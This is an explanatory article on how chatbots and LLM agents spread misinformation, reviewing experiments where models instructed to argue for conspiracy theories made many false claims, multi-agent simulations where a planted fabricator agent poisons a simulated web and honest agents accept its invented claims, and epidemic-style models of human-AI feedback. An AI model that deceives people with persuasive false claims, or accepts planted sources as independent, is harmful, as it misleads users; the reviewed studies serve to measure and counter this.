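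This reassuring evidence has limits. Likes and replies don't count people who read a post without reacting. Investigators can describe only the campaigns they have caught, which may be the clumsier ones, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its product did little harm. Operators' own reports, in contrast, exaggerate their effects, and OpenAI found the Russians taking credit for events they had not caused. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, concludes that AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains an open question.

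### What people believe after talking to a chatbot

Experiments have measured persuasion more directly. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In four experiments, they randomly assigned each participant to talk with an LLM instructed to argue for or against the theory. Participants rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

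When the models argued for the theory, most of them raised belief substantially:

| Model told to argue for the theory | False share of its factual claims | Change in belief (points) | Change in share willing to post in favour (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 26.5% | +13.6 | Not measured |
| Standard GPT-4o | 22.8% | +11.9 | Not measured |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be truthful | 5.9% | +4.6 | Not measured |
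| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | +23.2 | +8.8 |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | +20.9 | +8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | +16.1 | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6% | −14.0 | −20.8 |

GPT-5.2 lowered belief because it usually argued against the theory despite its instructions. GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference, but an instruction to use only accurate information cut its effect on belief by about two-thirds. GPT-4o still raised belief a little under that instruction. It could mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, much as an accurate headline about a doctor's death could make a vaccine look dangerous. Checking each statement separately would not detect this.

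These models seem to persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that the number of checkable claims in a conversation accounts for much of AI's advantage over expert human persuaders, and that it also predicted which humans were more persuasive. This is a correlation, so something else about conversations with many claims may explain part of the advantage. But if the claims themselves persuade, that would explain why false ones can work as well as true ones, since people can't easily check either during a conversation.

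The belief changes in Costello's experiments are probably larger than those from everyday use. The participants were undecided, and the models were told to persuade them over several exchanges and were allowed to lie in all but the truthful version. The team measured belief straight after the conversation and then corrected the false claims for ethical reasons, so nobody knows how long the effect would have lasted. Someone who asks a chatbot about a news story usually gets one answer from a system that isn't trying to mislead them. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) is closer to that situation. People switched sides to agree with the AI response they saw in 21% of cases, though some may have moved from a false belief to a true one.

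### Willingness to repeat the claim

In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants, both before and after the conversation, to write a social media post about the theory and rate how likely they were to share it. They counted participants as willing to post in favour of the theory if their post supported it and their rating was above 50.

Conversations that argued for the theory had a much smaller effect on participants' willingness to post in favour of it than conversations that argued against it. Among participants who talked to Claude or Grok, belief rose by more than 20 points, but the share willing to post in favour rose by fewer than 9 percentage points. Conversations against the theory reduced that share by 23.9 points. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe, because sharing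 something false can damage their reputation.

The paper describes the effect of the misleading conversations on posts as small. In an epidemic model, though, 9 extra spreaders for every 100 people who talk to a chatbot could matter a great deal. The increases for Claude and Grok fell just short of statistical significance, so the experiment is better read as inconclusive about them than as evidence of no effect. It measured only stated intentions, and nobody published anything.

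There seem to be no field data on how often people repost chatbot answers. eNCA's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* describes how X users publicly ask the platform's built-in chatbot, Grok, to check posts. A wrong reply can reach every reader of the thread without anyone reposting it.

### From wrong answers to new spreaders

An error rate becomes a number of new spreaders only after several multiplications. In this example every input is invented, and nobody asks about the claim more than once:

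| Invented input | Value | Result per day |
|---|---|---|
| People who use the chatbot | 100 million | 100 million users |
| Questions per person | 5 | 500 million questions |
| Share of questions about one disputed claim | 1 in 10,000 | 50,000 questions |
| Share of answers that present the claim as true | 10% | 5,000 false answers |
| Share of recipients who repeat it and otherwise would not have | 2% | 100 new spreaders |

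Each false answer creates 0.02 new spreaders, far below the threshold of 1, but the chatbot still adds 100 spreaders a day. If the claim has R = 0.9 among people, each of those 100 spreaders starts a chain of 10 on average, including the first, for a total of 1,000 a day. The claim would die out if only people spread it, but it can persist as long as the chatbot keeps supplying it.

Halving any input halves the result, but some inputs are much more uncertain than others. Audits have found error rates between about 5% and 70%, a fourteenfold range. The share of questions about a given claim could be a thousand times higher or lower than in the example, and only the companies have the records to measure it. Google was referring to this share when it said NPR's questions were rare. The inputs can also depend on one another. Error rates tend to be highest on obscure claims, which few people ask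 about, so multiplying a high error rate from one audit by the traffic for a famous claim would greatly overestimate the result.

The last input is also easy to overestimate. Someone who asks why Ukraine bombed a monastery has usually heard the claim already and might have repeated it anyway. The table also leaves out the people whom correct answers stop from posting. In Costello's experiment, Claude's misleading conversations raised willingness to post by 8.8 points, while conversations against the theory lowered it by 23.9 points. If actual posting changed by the same amounts, a chatbot would have to be wrong about 73% of the time before it caused more posts than it prevented. That threshold applies to undecided people in a conversation meant to persuade them, and it isn't reassuring about claims the chatbot invents, which users would never have come across otherwise.

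## How false claims spread among AI agents

AI agents can pass a false claim to one another through messages, saved notes and web pages, without any person repeating it. Two experiments from October 2026 measured this in simulated groups. In the first, agents learned only how many of their peers believed a claim. In the second, they could also search a small web and publish to it.

### How many peers it takes

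*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) measured how likely an agent is to accept a claim when k of its ten peers already have. The claims were forecasts such as "Tomorrow it will be 22°C in Boston". A model cannot check a forecast against what it has learned, and the researchers could make the claim less plausible by raising the forecast temperature.

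Each prompt gave the claim and the number of peers who had accepted it, and asked for one word, ADOPT or DECLINE. An LLM gives every possible next piece of text a score, so the team could calculate the probability from a single run. If a and d are the scores for the beginnings of the two words, the probability of adoption is:

p(k) = 1/(1 + e^(−(a − d)))

The probability that an agent adopts a claim follows an S-shaped curve as k, the number of peers who accept it, increases. It stays low while k is small, then climbs steeply and levels off. An agent had a 50% chance of adopting a plausible temperature when three peers accepted it if those peers were professional meteorologists, but it took about 9.4 peers if they were "people known for spreading rumors". An S-shaped curve is typical of complex contagion, whereas in simple contagion the first exposure would raise the probability most.

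The agent's instructions mattered even more. Agents with a credulous persona adopted a claim after one peer had, while those with a sceptical persona never did, however many peers accepted it. Background information also had an effect. Agents needed more peer support to accept a temperature of 22°C if the prompt mentioned a heat wave or a cold snap.

The standard prompt encouraged the S-shape with the sentence "If enough trusted peers accept a claim, you tend to accept it too". Banerjee and Moghaddas cite earlier work by Mehdizadeh and Hilbert that also found S-shaped responses, so the shape may not depend on this wording alone. But the exact thresholds are probably a poor guide to how agents with other instructions would behave.

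### Clusters and lasting agreement

The team then connected 30 agents in a network, with about six neighbours each, and made 12% of the agents believers. At each of 15 steps, every undecided agent received the share of its neighbours who believed the claim as a number out of ten, so three of six neighbours became five of ten peers. The agent then adopted the claim with the probability measured for that number.

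An average of 67% of agents ended up believing the claim in clustered networks, where an agent's neighbours tend to be neighbours of one another, compared with 43% in random networks with the same number of links. This fits complex contagion, since an undecided agent in a cluster is more likely to have several believing neighbours at once. The team ran this test at 36°C, close to the point where the same claim sometimes spread through the group and sometimes died out. The shape of the network would probably matter less for claims far from that point, because their outcomes were more predictable.

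The simulation may exaggerate how far claims spread, because it makes a fresh random draw at every step. An agent with a 5% chance of adopting a claim at each step has a 54% chance of adopting it within 15 steps. But a real agent that has declined once may well decline again if nothing has changed.

To test persistence, Banerjee and Moghaddas measured a second curve, the chance that an agent that already believes a claim will keep believing it when k of its ten peers still do. They then raised the share of permanent believers, which never abandon the claim, from zero to 40% and lowered it again. The group came to believe the claim only when the share of permanent believers was substantial. Once the group believed it, all the agents kept believing even after the permanent believers were gone. The difference between raising and lowering the share was greatest for implausible claims, which were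 the hardest to establish.

But nothing in the simulation contradicted the claim. Once all the agents believed it, each learned only that its ten peers still did, and none received a correction, a competing claim or the next day's weather. The test therefore shows that agreement lasts when nothing challenges it, but not whether it would last if the agents saw contrary evidence.

The models were also small. The main one, from the Qwen family, had 3 billion parameters (weights), and the second, from Mistral, had 7 billion. The same patterns appeared with the Mistral model and with claims about commuting times into Boston, although the advantage of clustered networks was smaller in both cases. Forecasts about weather and traffic are neither true nor false yet, so the results may not carry over to claims that a model can judge, at least partly, from what it knows.

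### One round on a simulated web

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, tested 540 false claims about invented things, including products, company divisions and mathematical results. Each group of six agents had one fabricator, which was told to promote the claim, and five agents the team called honest, which were not told to favour either side.

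The fabricator starts alone. It sends a message to its neighbours and publishes an article on a simulated web that otherwise contains only real background pages, none of which mention the invented thing. Ten rounds follow, and in each one an honest agent goes through four steps:

1. It searches the web for the claim and receives excerpts from the top three pages.
2. It considers these excerpts, its neighbours' messages and its own notes, then answers "accept", "reject" or "uncertain" and writes a short message to its neighbours.
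3. It rewrites its private notes, which it keeps for the next round.
4. If it accepted the claim, it publishes an article supporting it, which every agent can find from the next round on.

In one run with GPT-5.5, the claim was that Xiaomi had released a wristband called the Smart Band Rowan in China in 2022. One honest agent was uncertain at first, because only one of its search results mentioned the Rowan and the others covered different Xiaomi bands. By the second round, all three results described the Rowan. The fabricator had written one, and two honest agents that had accepted the claim had written the others. The uncertain agent then accepted the claim too and published another article.

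Claude Sonnet 5 made the same mistake in a run about an invented Amazon division, when it called two articles that repeated the claim "independent sources". SEE Check had warned of this risk with bixonimania.

### Differences between models

When Yu and colleagues asked the ten models about the claims without messages or search results, the models accepted at most 9.1% of them. After ten rounds, the honest agents' acceptance rate ranged from 34% to 96%, depending on the model and the network. The table gives results for eight of the models in groups where every agent could message every other. The last column comes from a separate test on 100 of the claims, in which the fabricator always ran on the small model Qwen3-8B.

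| Honest agents' model | Asked alone | Fabricator on the same model | Fabricator on Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 96.0% | 93.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 87.7% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% | 84.4% | Same model |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.0% | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1% | 64.7% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 52.3% | 30.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 47.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 34.0% | 17.6% |

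Yu and colleagues stress that larger models were not consistently harder to fool. Newer models may be, since GPT-5.5 and the two Claude models, the only ones released in 2026, were fooled least often. These three also did much better against the small model's articles than against those of a fabricator as capable as themselves. This could be because the more capable fabricator writes better or because models tend to trust text that resembles their own, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

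Agents in a group mostly accepted or rejected a claim together. With Qwen3-8B, all five honest agents accepted 81.7% of the claims, and the average acceptance rate for the other claims was about 15%. Across the four Qwen models, acceptance fell from 98% for highly plausible claims to 82% for impossible ones, such as the discovery of a largest prime number.

### The article did most of the work

The shape of the network had little effect on how many agents eventually accepted a claim, which seems to conflict with Banerjee and Moghaddas's result. The simulated web probably explains the difference, because every agent, whatever its position in the network, could find the fabricator's article by searching.

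Yu and colleagues tested each channel separately with Qwen3-8B. Acceptance was 85.0% with web search alone, 27.5% with messages alone and 6.6% with private notes alone. With all three, it was 84.4%, and it fell only to 83.1% when the honest agents were not allowed to publish, so their own articles added little. In a further test without interaction, one fabricated page among ten search results led to 88.1% acceptance.

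For this model, then, the experiment measured how often agents accepted a claim from one planted source more than how it spread between them. The fabricator broadcast the claim to the agents, and most of those that accepted it would have done so without reading one another's articles. Agents that hesitate, as the GPT-5.5 agent did over the Rowan, may depend more on their peers' articles, but the team did not repeat the channel test on stronger models.

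The claims also favoured the fabricator, because every one was about a data void, a subject with little reliable coverage. The results therefore don't show how agents would handle a false claim about a well-covered subject.

### After the fabricator leaves

In another test, Yu and colleagues removed the fabricator at round 5 but left its articles and the other agents' notes in place. By round 10, acceptance had changed by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility, for both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. This is unsurprising if the agents relied mainly on the articles, which they could still find. Deleting the articles would have been a more revealing test, because it would have shown whether agents continued to accept the claim when only their notes remained.

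The team also tried four countermeasures on Qwen3-8B. Two were preventive and ran from the start, and two were corrective and began after round 5.

| Measure | Type | What the honest agents received | Final acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 84.4% |
| Official-source labels | Preventive | A tag on the original background pages | 83.4% |
| Reminder | Preventive | An instruction to judge independently and assess information before relying on it | 79.7% |
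| Refutation | Corrective | One article disputing the claim, which they could find by searching | 57.1% |
| Platform notice | Corrective | A message to every honest agent that a review had found the claim false | 27.8% |

The corrective measures may have worked better than the preventive ones because they addressed the specific claim, which neither preventive measure mentioned. The experiment therefore doesn't show that correction works better than prevention in general. The labels had especially little chance of working, because the pages they marked as official contained nothing about the invented thing. A warning about the specific claim before the fabricator's first message might have worked at least as well as the later notice. Every claim was also false, so the experiment doesn't show whether a notice that wrongly called a true claim false would have been just as persuasive.

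A general warning can help more when models can draw on some knowledge of their own. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, had three agents debate questions with known answers after one or more of them had read a false passage. No agent had instructions to deceive. When all three had read the passage and they voted on the answer, a one-sentence warning that the information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points. An extra agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote never improved accuracy, perhaps because the others had already stated their answers.

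Becker and colleagues also tested whether debate itself protects a group by comparing it with a vote among three copies of a model that never communicated. With one misinformed agent, debate was no better than the vote, and on moral questions it was worse. The other two agents usually prevailed because they outnumbered the misinformed one. With two or three misinformed agents, debate helped in most cases, by up to 24 points. The misinformed agent was no more persuasive than any other dissenter, but it disagreed more often, and it had more influence when it spoke last.

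Agents may also share a memory, where a false entry can outlast the conversation that produced it. In the experiments in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026), 1,695 false beliefs entered such a memory and none was corrected. Agents could contest or replace entries, but none of the policies tested ever withdrew an entry, so this result reflects the policies chosen.

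### Thirty rewrites of a news story

In the experiments so far, the claim stayed the same. *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models* (Maurya, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) studied how a story changes as agents retell it. The researchers gave GPT-4o 21 personas, including a medical expert, a young parent and a conservative religious leader, and passed ten short news articles down chains of 30 rewrites. After each rewrite, another LLM checked whether the text still answered ten factual questions about the original. The score was the number of answers lost, averaged over the chain. The researchers labelled an average of up to 1 a factual error, up to 3 a lie, and anything higher propaganda.

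When personas were mixed at random, 179 of 210 chains (85%) reached the top tier, compared with 66 of 210 (31%) when the same persona did all 30 rewrites. Expert and neutral personas preserved the facts best.

These labels are misleading because the score counts omissions as well as distortions. A rewrite that left out four of the ten facts and added nothing false would count as propaganda. The study is better evidence that retelling loses facts than that it introduces false claims.

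Maurya and colleagues attribute the result for mixed chains to interactions between different personas. A simpler explanation is that every mixed chain included at least two of the eight personas that averaged in the top tier on their own, because no persona could appear more than twice in a chain and each chain therefore used at least 15 of the 21. Once one of these eight drops a fact, later agents have only the shortened text to work from and can rarely restore it.

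### What agents do on Moltbook

The largest public record of AI agents interacting outside a laboratory comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-style site for agents that launched on 27 January 2026. By late March it had about 2.4 million posts and 14.3 million comments, according to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026). Researchers have studied the site's conversations in detail, but none seem to have measured how a particular false claim passes from agent to agent.

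Agents on Moltbook seem to influence one another very little. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.3 million posts and found that 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads. In 85.6% of conversations, nobody responded to any of the replies. There was almost no open disagreement, and only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments received a downvote. Other agents would therefore rarely object to a false claim, but they might not adopt it either. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) likewise found that agents barely adapted to feedback or to the agents they interacted with.

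Laboratory agents behave differently from those on Moltbook partly because researchers show them the claim and require an answer. Most Moltbook agents instead fetch a checklist from the site every 30 minutes and work through it. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived versions of the site's instructions and found that agents ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until it became a step in the checklist. The lack of influence among agents on Moltbook may therefore be due as much to the checklist as to the models. If an operator added a step to repost interesting news, the same agents could spread false claims efficiently.

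A claim that appears to spread among agents could be the work of a few people with many accounts. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* warns that researchers cannot tell whether an account is autonomous or directed by a person, and *When Agents Talk* (2026) profiles two dedicated spam campaigns on the site.

Deployed agents can influence one another when they share a task. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) describes a group of agents that acted on a mistaken belief about how their work would be judged. They had accepted the belief partly because one agent asserted it and another agreed. The public record doesn't show how often agents challenged such errors.

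The experiment by Yu and colleagues is closest to real use when an agent searches the web for something that only its inventor has written about. The Apollo-9 wristband case showed that commercial chatbots can fail in this situation. But when Guerra and colleagues planted pages on the real web, chatbots used or linked to them in only 31% of answers. This figure and the one from Yu and colleagues measure different things, but real search engines don't always find a planted page, whereas the simulated one nearly always had little else to return.

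## Models that join people and AI systems in one loop

A false claim can still spread if people and AI systems keep passing it to each other, even if it would die out in either group alone. Epidemiologists face the same problem with diseases that infect several species. *Potential for Rabies Control through Dog Vaccination in Wildlife-Abundant Communities of Tanzania* treats dogs as one type of host and all other carnivores as another, because vaccination campaigns target only the dogs. The same method gives a reproduction number for a population of people and AI systems.

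### A reproduction number for two types of spreader

An AI system counts as a spreader here if it states the claim as true to people or to other systems. Four averages then describe the loop. The values below are invented for illustration:

| | New human spreaders | New AI spreaders |
|---|---|---|
| Created by one human spreader | R_hh = 0.8 | R_ha = 0.3 |
| Created by one AI spreader | R_ah = 0.4 | R_aa = 0.5 |

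Epidemiologists call such a table a next-generation matrix. *Bounds on R₀ and final epidemic size* (2026) defines the reproduction number of the whole population as the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which is the factor by which the number of spreaders eventually multiplies in each generation. The eigenvalues λ are the solutions of:

(λ − R_hh)(λ − R_aa) = R_ha × R_ah

Suppose R_hh and R_aa are both below 1. As λ increases from the larger of them, the left side rises from zero, and at λ = 1 it equals (1 − R_hh)(1 − R_aa). If the right side is greater than that, the solution must lie above 1. The claim therefore grows when:

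R_ha × R_ah > (1 − R_hh)(1 − R_aa)

In the example, the product of the two cross terms is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, which is above the threshold of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, so the claim grows (λ ≈ 1.03). If either cross term falls by 20%, the product drops to 0.096 and λ to about 0.99, so the claim dies out.

Tracing the claim through one round trip gives the same result. A human spreader starts a chain of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 people on average, including the first. Those five pass the claim to 1.5 AI systems, each of which starts a chain of two, for a total of three AI spreaders. The three create 1.2 new human spreaders, so each round trip multiplies the number of people starting chains by 1.2, or by 0.96 after the cut.

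A claim just below the threshold can still reach many more people than it would without AI:

| Product of the cross terms | λ | Average number of human spreaders, starting from one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.03 | Keeps growing |
| 0.096 (one cross term cut by 20%) | 0.99 | 125 |
| 0.06 (one cross term cut by 50%) | 0.94 | 12.5 |
| 0 (one cross term removed) | 0.80 | 5 |

The matrix also shows how much each route would have to shrink to stop the growth. With these numbers, it would take a cut of 5% in R_hh, 17% in either cross term or 20% in R_aa. To find the effect of making people less willing to repeat the claim wherever they heard it, one can use the type reproduction number, which *Structure of epidemic models* gives for two groups. For people, it is:

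T = R_hh + (R_ha × R_ah)/(1 − R_aa) = 0.8 + 0.12/0.5 = 1.04

T is the average number of new human spreaders that one human spreader creates, directly or through a chain of AI systems. A reduction of 1 − 1/T, or about 4%, would be enough to stop the claim. If R_aa were above 1, no change in people's behaviour could stop it, because it would keep spreading among the AI systems.

### How AI systems differ from a second species

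It is unclear what should count as one AI spreader, which could be a single answer, an agent or a chatbot with 100 million users. The choice doesn't change λ as long as all four terms use the same unit. If a chatbot creates 1,200 human spreaders and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting the claim into the chatbot, the product of these two numbers is still 0.12.

The small number of widely used chatbots is a more serious problem, because the matrix assumes a large supply of people and AI systems that do not yet hold the claim. If there are only six major chatbots and all six have picked up the claim, people can't "infect" any more. The chatbots then act as a steady source, like the one in the earlier example that added 100 human spreaders a day, and can keep the claim spreading even if the loop is below its threshold.

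The reproduction number also doesn't measure how fast a claim spreads. At λ = 1.03, the number of spreaders doubles in about 26 generations. Doubling takes less than a month if a generation lasts a day, as it can with retrieval, but years if a generation lasts months, as it can with training.

### Bos and Bosi's model of retraining

*AI Contagion in Social Networks* (Bos and Bosi, 2026) models a loop in which people learn from AI systems and developers retrain those systems on what people write. The model tracks the size of errors instead of the number of spreaders. It measures error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when someone's beliefs match the truth and grows as those beliefs move away from it.

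Let e be the average error among people and q the error of the AI. In each period they change as follows:

e(t+1) = m × e(t) + b × q(t)

q(t+1) = (1 − γ) × e(t) + γ × q(t)

where m = (1 − δ)(1 − μ)α and b = (1 − δ)μ(1 − κ).

Here μ is the share of people's information that comes from AI, and α is the factor by which reposting and ranking amplify errors in human communication. People correct or forget a fraction δ of the errors in each period. A regulator filters out a fraction κ of the AI's errors before they reach anyone, and γ is the weight that retraining gives to the AI's past state. The equations form a two-by-two matrix:

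| | People's error now | AI's error now |
|---|---|---|
| People's error next period | m | b |
| AI's error next period | 1 − γ | γ |

Under the condition from the two-type model, with m and γ in place of R_hh and R_aa, errors grow if b(1 − γ) > (1 − m)(1 − γ). The factor 1 − γ cancels, so errors grow when m + b > 1 and fade when m + b < 1. The retraining weight γ therefore affects how quickly errors change, but not whether they grow or fade.

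The full model has a separate error for each person in a network. Bos and Bosi show that, in the long run, the two averages are enough to determine stability. Local errors last longer in divided communities, but this does not change the threshold.

Setting m + b = 1 and solving for κ gives the minimum filtering needed for stability, which Bos and Bosi call the policy frontier:

κ* = 1 − [1 − α(1 − δ)(1 − μ)]/[(1 − δ)μ]

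They conclude that if a network is stable without AI, which means α(1 − δ) < 1, the required filtering increases with the AI share μ. They use this result to argue for regulating AI output before it reaches the public, along the lines of the EU's AI Act.

### Whether AI replaces human communication or adds to it

The equations do not support that conclusion. Without any filtering, m + b can be written as:

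m + b = (1 − μ) × α(1 − δ) + μ × (1 − δ)

This is a weighted average of α(1 − δ) and 1 − δ. Because people correct some errors, 1 − δ is below 1. If α(1 − δ) is also below 1, the average is below 1 for any value of μ. In this model, AI therefore cannot destabilise a network that was stable without it.

The formula's value for κ* rises with μ in such a network, as Bos and Bosi say, but it is always negative, which means that the network needs no filtering. Its highest value is −δ/(1 − δ), or about −0.11 when δ = 0.1.

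If the network is unstable without AI, the filtering it needs falls as the AI share, μ, rises. With α = 1.2 and δ = 0.1, the network needs 69% filtering at an AI share of 10%, but only 10% at a share of 30%. Above a share of about 44%, it needs none. More AI makes this network more stable because it replaces human communication, which amplifies errors by 20%, and the model doesn't apply that amplification to what people get from AI.

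The two-type model allows the opposite result because of one difference in its assumptions. There, R_hh stays at 0.8 however much people use AI, so AI adds to human communication. Bos and Bosi multiply human communication by 1 − μ, so AI replaces it. Removing that factor from their model gives the last column of this table:

| AI share (μ) | AI replaces human communication, α = 1.0 | AI replaces human communication, α = 1.2 | AI adds to human communication, α = 1.0 |
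|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No filtering needed | Unstable even with complete filtering | No filtering needed |
| 10% | No filtering needed | 69% | No filtering needed |
| 20% | No filtering needed | 24% | 44% |
| 30% | No filtering needed | 10% | 63% |
| 50% | No filtering needed | No filtering needed | 78% |

All three columns use δ = 0.1. Bos and Bosi's policy conclusion fits the last column, where AI can destabilise a stable network and greater use of AI requires more filtering.

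AI probably both replaces human communication and adds to it. Asking a chatbot instead of a friend replaces a human conversation, and Bos and Bosi cite evidence that AI has reduced participation in online knowledge communities. Grok's public replies on X, however, add to conversations people are already having. Even a small net addition can make an unfiltered network unstable. With α = 1.0 and δ = 0.1, this happens once the AI share passes 56% if AI displaces 80% as much communication as it supplies.

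The paper's warning is better supported by another part of the paper, where Bos and Bosi let people choose how much effort to put into checking. People then check less as AI use rises, which lowers δ. For example, a network with α = 1.05 and δ = 0.1 is stable without AI. If an AI share of 30% reduced δ to 0.02, m + b would be about 1.01 and errors would grow, even though AI had replaced some human communication.

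Filtering can also be worthwhile in a stable network. If the AI keeps making the same amount of error and does not learn from people, people's average error settles at bq/(1 − m). With α = 1.0, δ = 0.1 and no filtering, that is 47% of the AI's error when the AI share is 10%, and 73% when it is 30%. In this case, a larger AI share raises people's lasting error, and halving the AI's error halves it.

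The model is less reliable when errors grow, because Bos and Bosi describe their equations as an approximation for beliefs close to the truth. The equations can't be used to predict how large an error would become. The amplification factor α is also an assumption. Bos and Bosi motivate the equations with the idea that people average one another's beliefs, but averaging alone can't amplify errors, so something else has to make α greater than 1.

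### Repeated averaging with an AI in the middle

In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied where beliefs settle when people and an AI learn from each other. They began with the DeGroot model, in which everyone repeatedly replaces their estimate with a weighted average of their own and other people's.

For example, suppose Ann's estimate of some quantity is 0 and Ben's is 30. In each round, Ann gives 80% of the weight to her own estimate and 20% to Ben's, while Ben gives 60% to his own and 40% to Ann's. Their estimates are 6 and 18 after one round, 8.4 and 13.2 after two, and eventually both settle at 10. If their original evidence was equally good, they should have settled at 15. Acemoglu and colleagues call this difference of 5 the learning gap. It arises because Ann gives Ben's estimate less weight than he gives hers, so her evidence affects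 the result more.

The researchers then added an AI aggregator. In each round, person i gives a share β_i of the weight to the AI's output and the rest to the usual average. The AI's output also changes:

new output = ρ × old output + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of people's current beliefs

The weights in that average, called training weights, represent how much each group contributes to the AI's training data. A low ρ means the AI updates quickly. Beliefs in this model always converge, so errors cannot grow without limit as they can in Bos and Bosi's model.

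Their main result concerns a majority and a minority who mostly listen to their own group. The researchers asked whether a single choice of training weights could reduce the learning gap across a range of segregation levels and for every combination of AI use in the two groups. They proved that there is a threshold for ρ above which the AI updates so fast that essentially no choice works in every case, while a range of choices does if it updates more slowly.

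Their formula for the final belief makes it possible to work through an example. Suppose the majority is twice as large as the minority, and people are ten times as likely to be connected within their group as across groups. The majority's evidence should then have 67% of the influence on the final belief, but without AI it has 78%. The table gives the majority's influence when the AI's training weights match the population:

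| Weight given to the AI | Fast updating (ρ = 0.1) | Slow updating (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% in both groups | 71% | 68% |
| 5% in the majority, 90% in the minority | 85% | 76% |
| 90% in the majority, 5% in the minority | 53% | 63% |

With slow updating, all three results are closer to 67% than the result without AI. With fast updating, the AI makes learning worse whenever one group uses it much more than the other. The majority gets too much influence when mainly the minority uses the AI, and too little when mainly the majority uses it. Changing the training weights to correct one case would make the other worse.

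Slow updating helps because the AI's first output is based on people's original evidence, before they have influenced one another. Slow updating preserves more of that output, which fast updating soon replaces with beliefs the AI has helped to shape.

But the model also makes slow updating look better than it would be in practice. In the model, people receive all their evidence at the start and nothing new happens, so an AI loses nothing by being out of date. Real chatbots have to deal with breaking news and changing rules. The theorem is therefore a good reason to preserve evidence that AI has not influenced, but a weak argument for updating AI systems less often.

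### Local and global aggregators

Acemoglu and colleagues also compared one global AI with several local aggregators, which could be specialised AI models or local newspapers. This version has two topics, and each group has first-hand evidence about only one of them. Each local aggregator covers one topic and learns about it only from the group with that evidence. That group also relies on the aggregator more than the other group does.

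Local aggregators reduced the learning gap on both topics compared with having no aggregator. Replacing them with a global aggregator made learning worse on at least one topic. The global aggregator uses the same training weights for both topics, so giving more weight to one group improves learning on the topic that group knows about and worsens it on the other.

This result depends on knowing who has good evidence, because a local aggregator that learned from a badly informed community would not have the same advantage. The comparison is also less about size than the word "global" suggests. A single chatbot could behave like a set of local aggregators if it searches for different sources on each topic and finds the people who know the subject.

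### Counting the same evidence twice

An AI can also make people too confident by repeating their opinions back to them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models N − 1 people who consult one LLM. Everyone keeps receiving new evidence about an unknown quantity. The LLM learns from people's beliefs, and they treat its answers as independent evidence, even though those answers are partly based on what they told it.

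Let λ₁ be how much the LLM trusts each person and λ₂ how much each person trusts the LLM. People's beliefs fail to converge to the truth if:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

This is the two-type condition with no spread within either group. With 100 people, the system crosses the threshold when both levels of trust are just above 0.1. Confidence in early random errors then grows faster than new evidence can correct it. In practice, λ₁ and λ₂ may change as the number of users grows. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight when it comes from a larger group.

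They also looked for signs of such a loop in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT models. They expected users' messages to become less varied after developers released versions trained on newer human data. On their main measure, which covered concepts related to morality, politics and religion, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes they could test. When they followed individual heavy users, the results on all six measures were in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant. Over the whole period, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users.

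This is weak evidence for the loop, because new versions differ in many ways besides their training data. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why variety dropped. Messages can also become less varied without becoming less accurate.

*Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents another model, which links people's thinking skills, data quality and AI capability. Its equations do not contain the supposed critical level of reliance on AI beyond which all three would deteriorate. For any fixed level of reliance above zero, they have a single stable equilibrium, which changes smoothly as reliance increases. AI capability also does not appear in the equation for people's skills, so the model has no feedback from AI capability to those skills. Wu and colleagues present the model as conceptual and have not validated it against data.

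### Model collapse and one-way spread

Earlier research mostly studied part of the loop. Studies of model collapse examine what happens when developers train each new model on the previous model's output. Rare information tends to disappear first. If a fact appears on one page in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 pages has a 37% chance of missing it, and a model trained only on that sample can't pass it on. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes an influential study by Shumailov and colleagues, who found that indiscriminate training on model output caused "irreversible defects".

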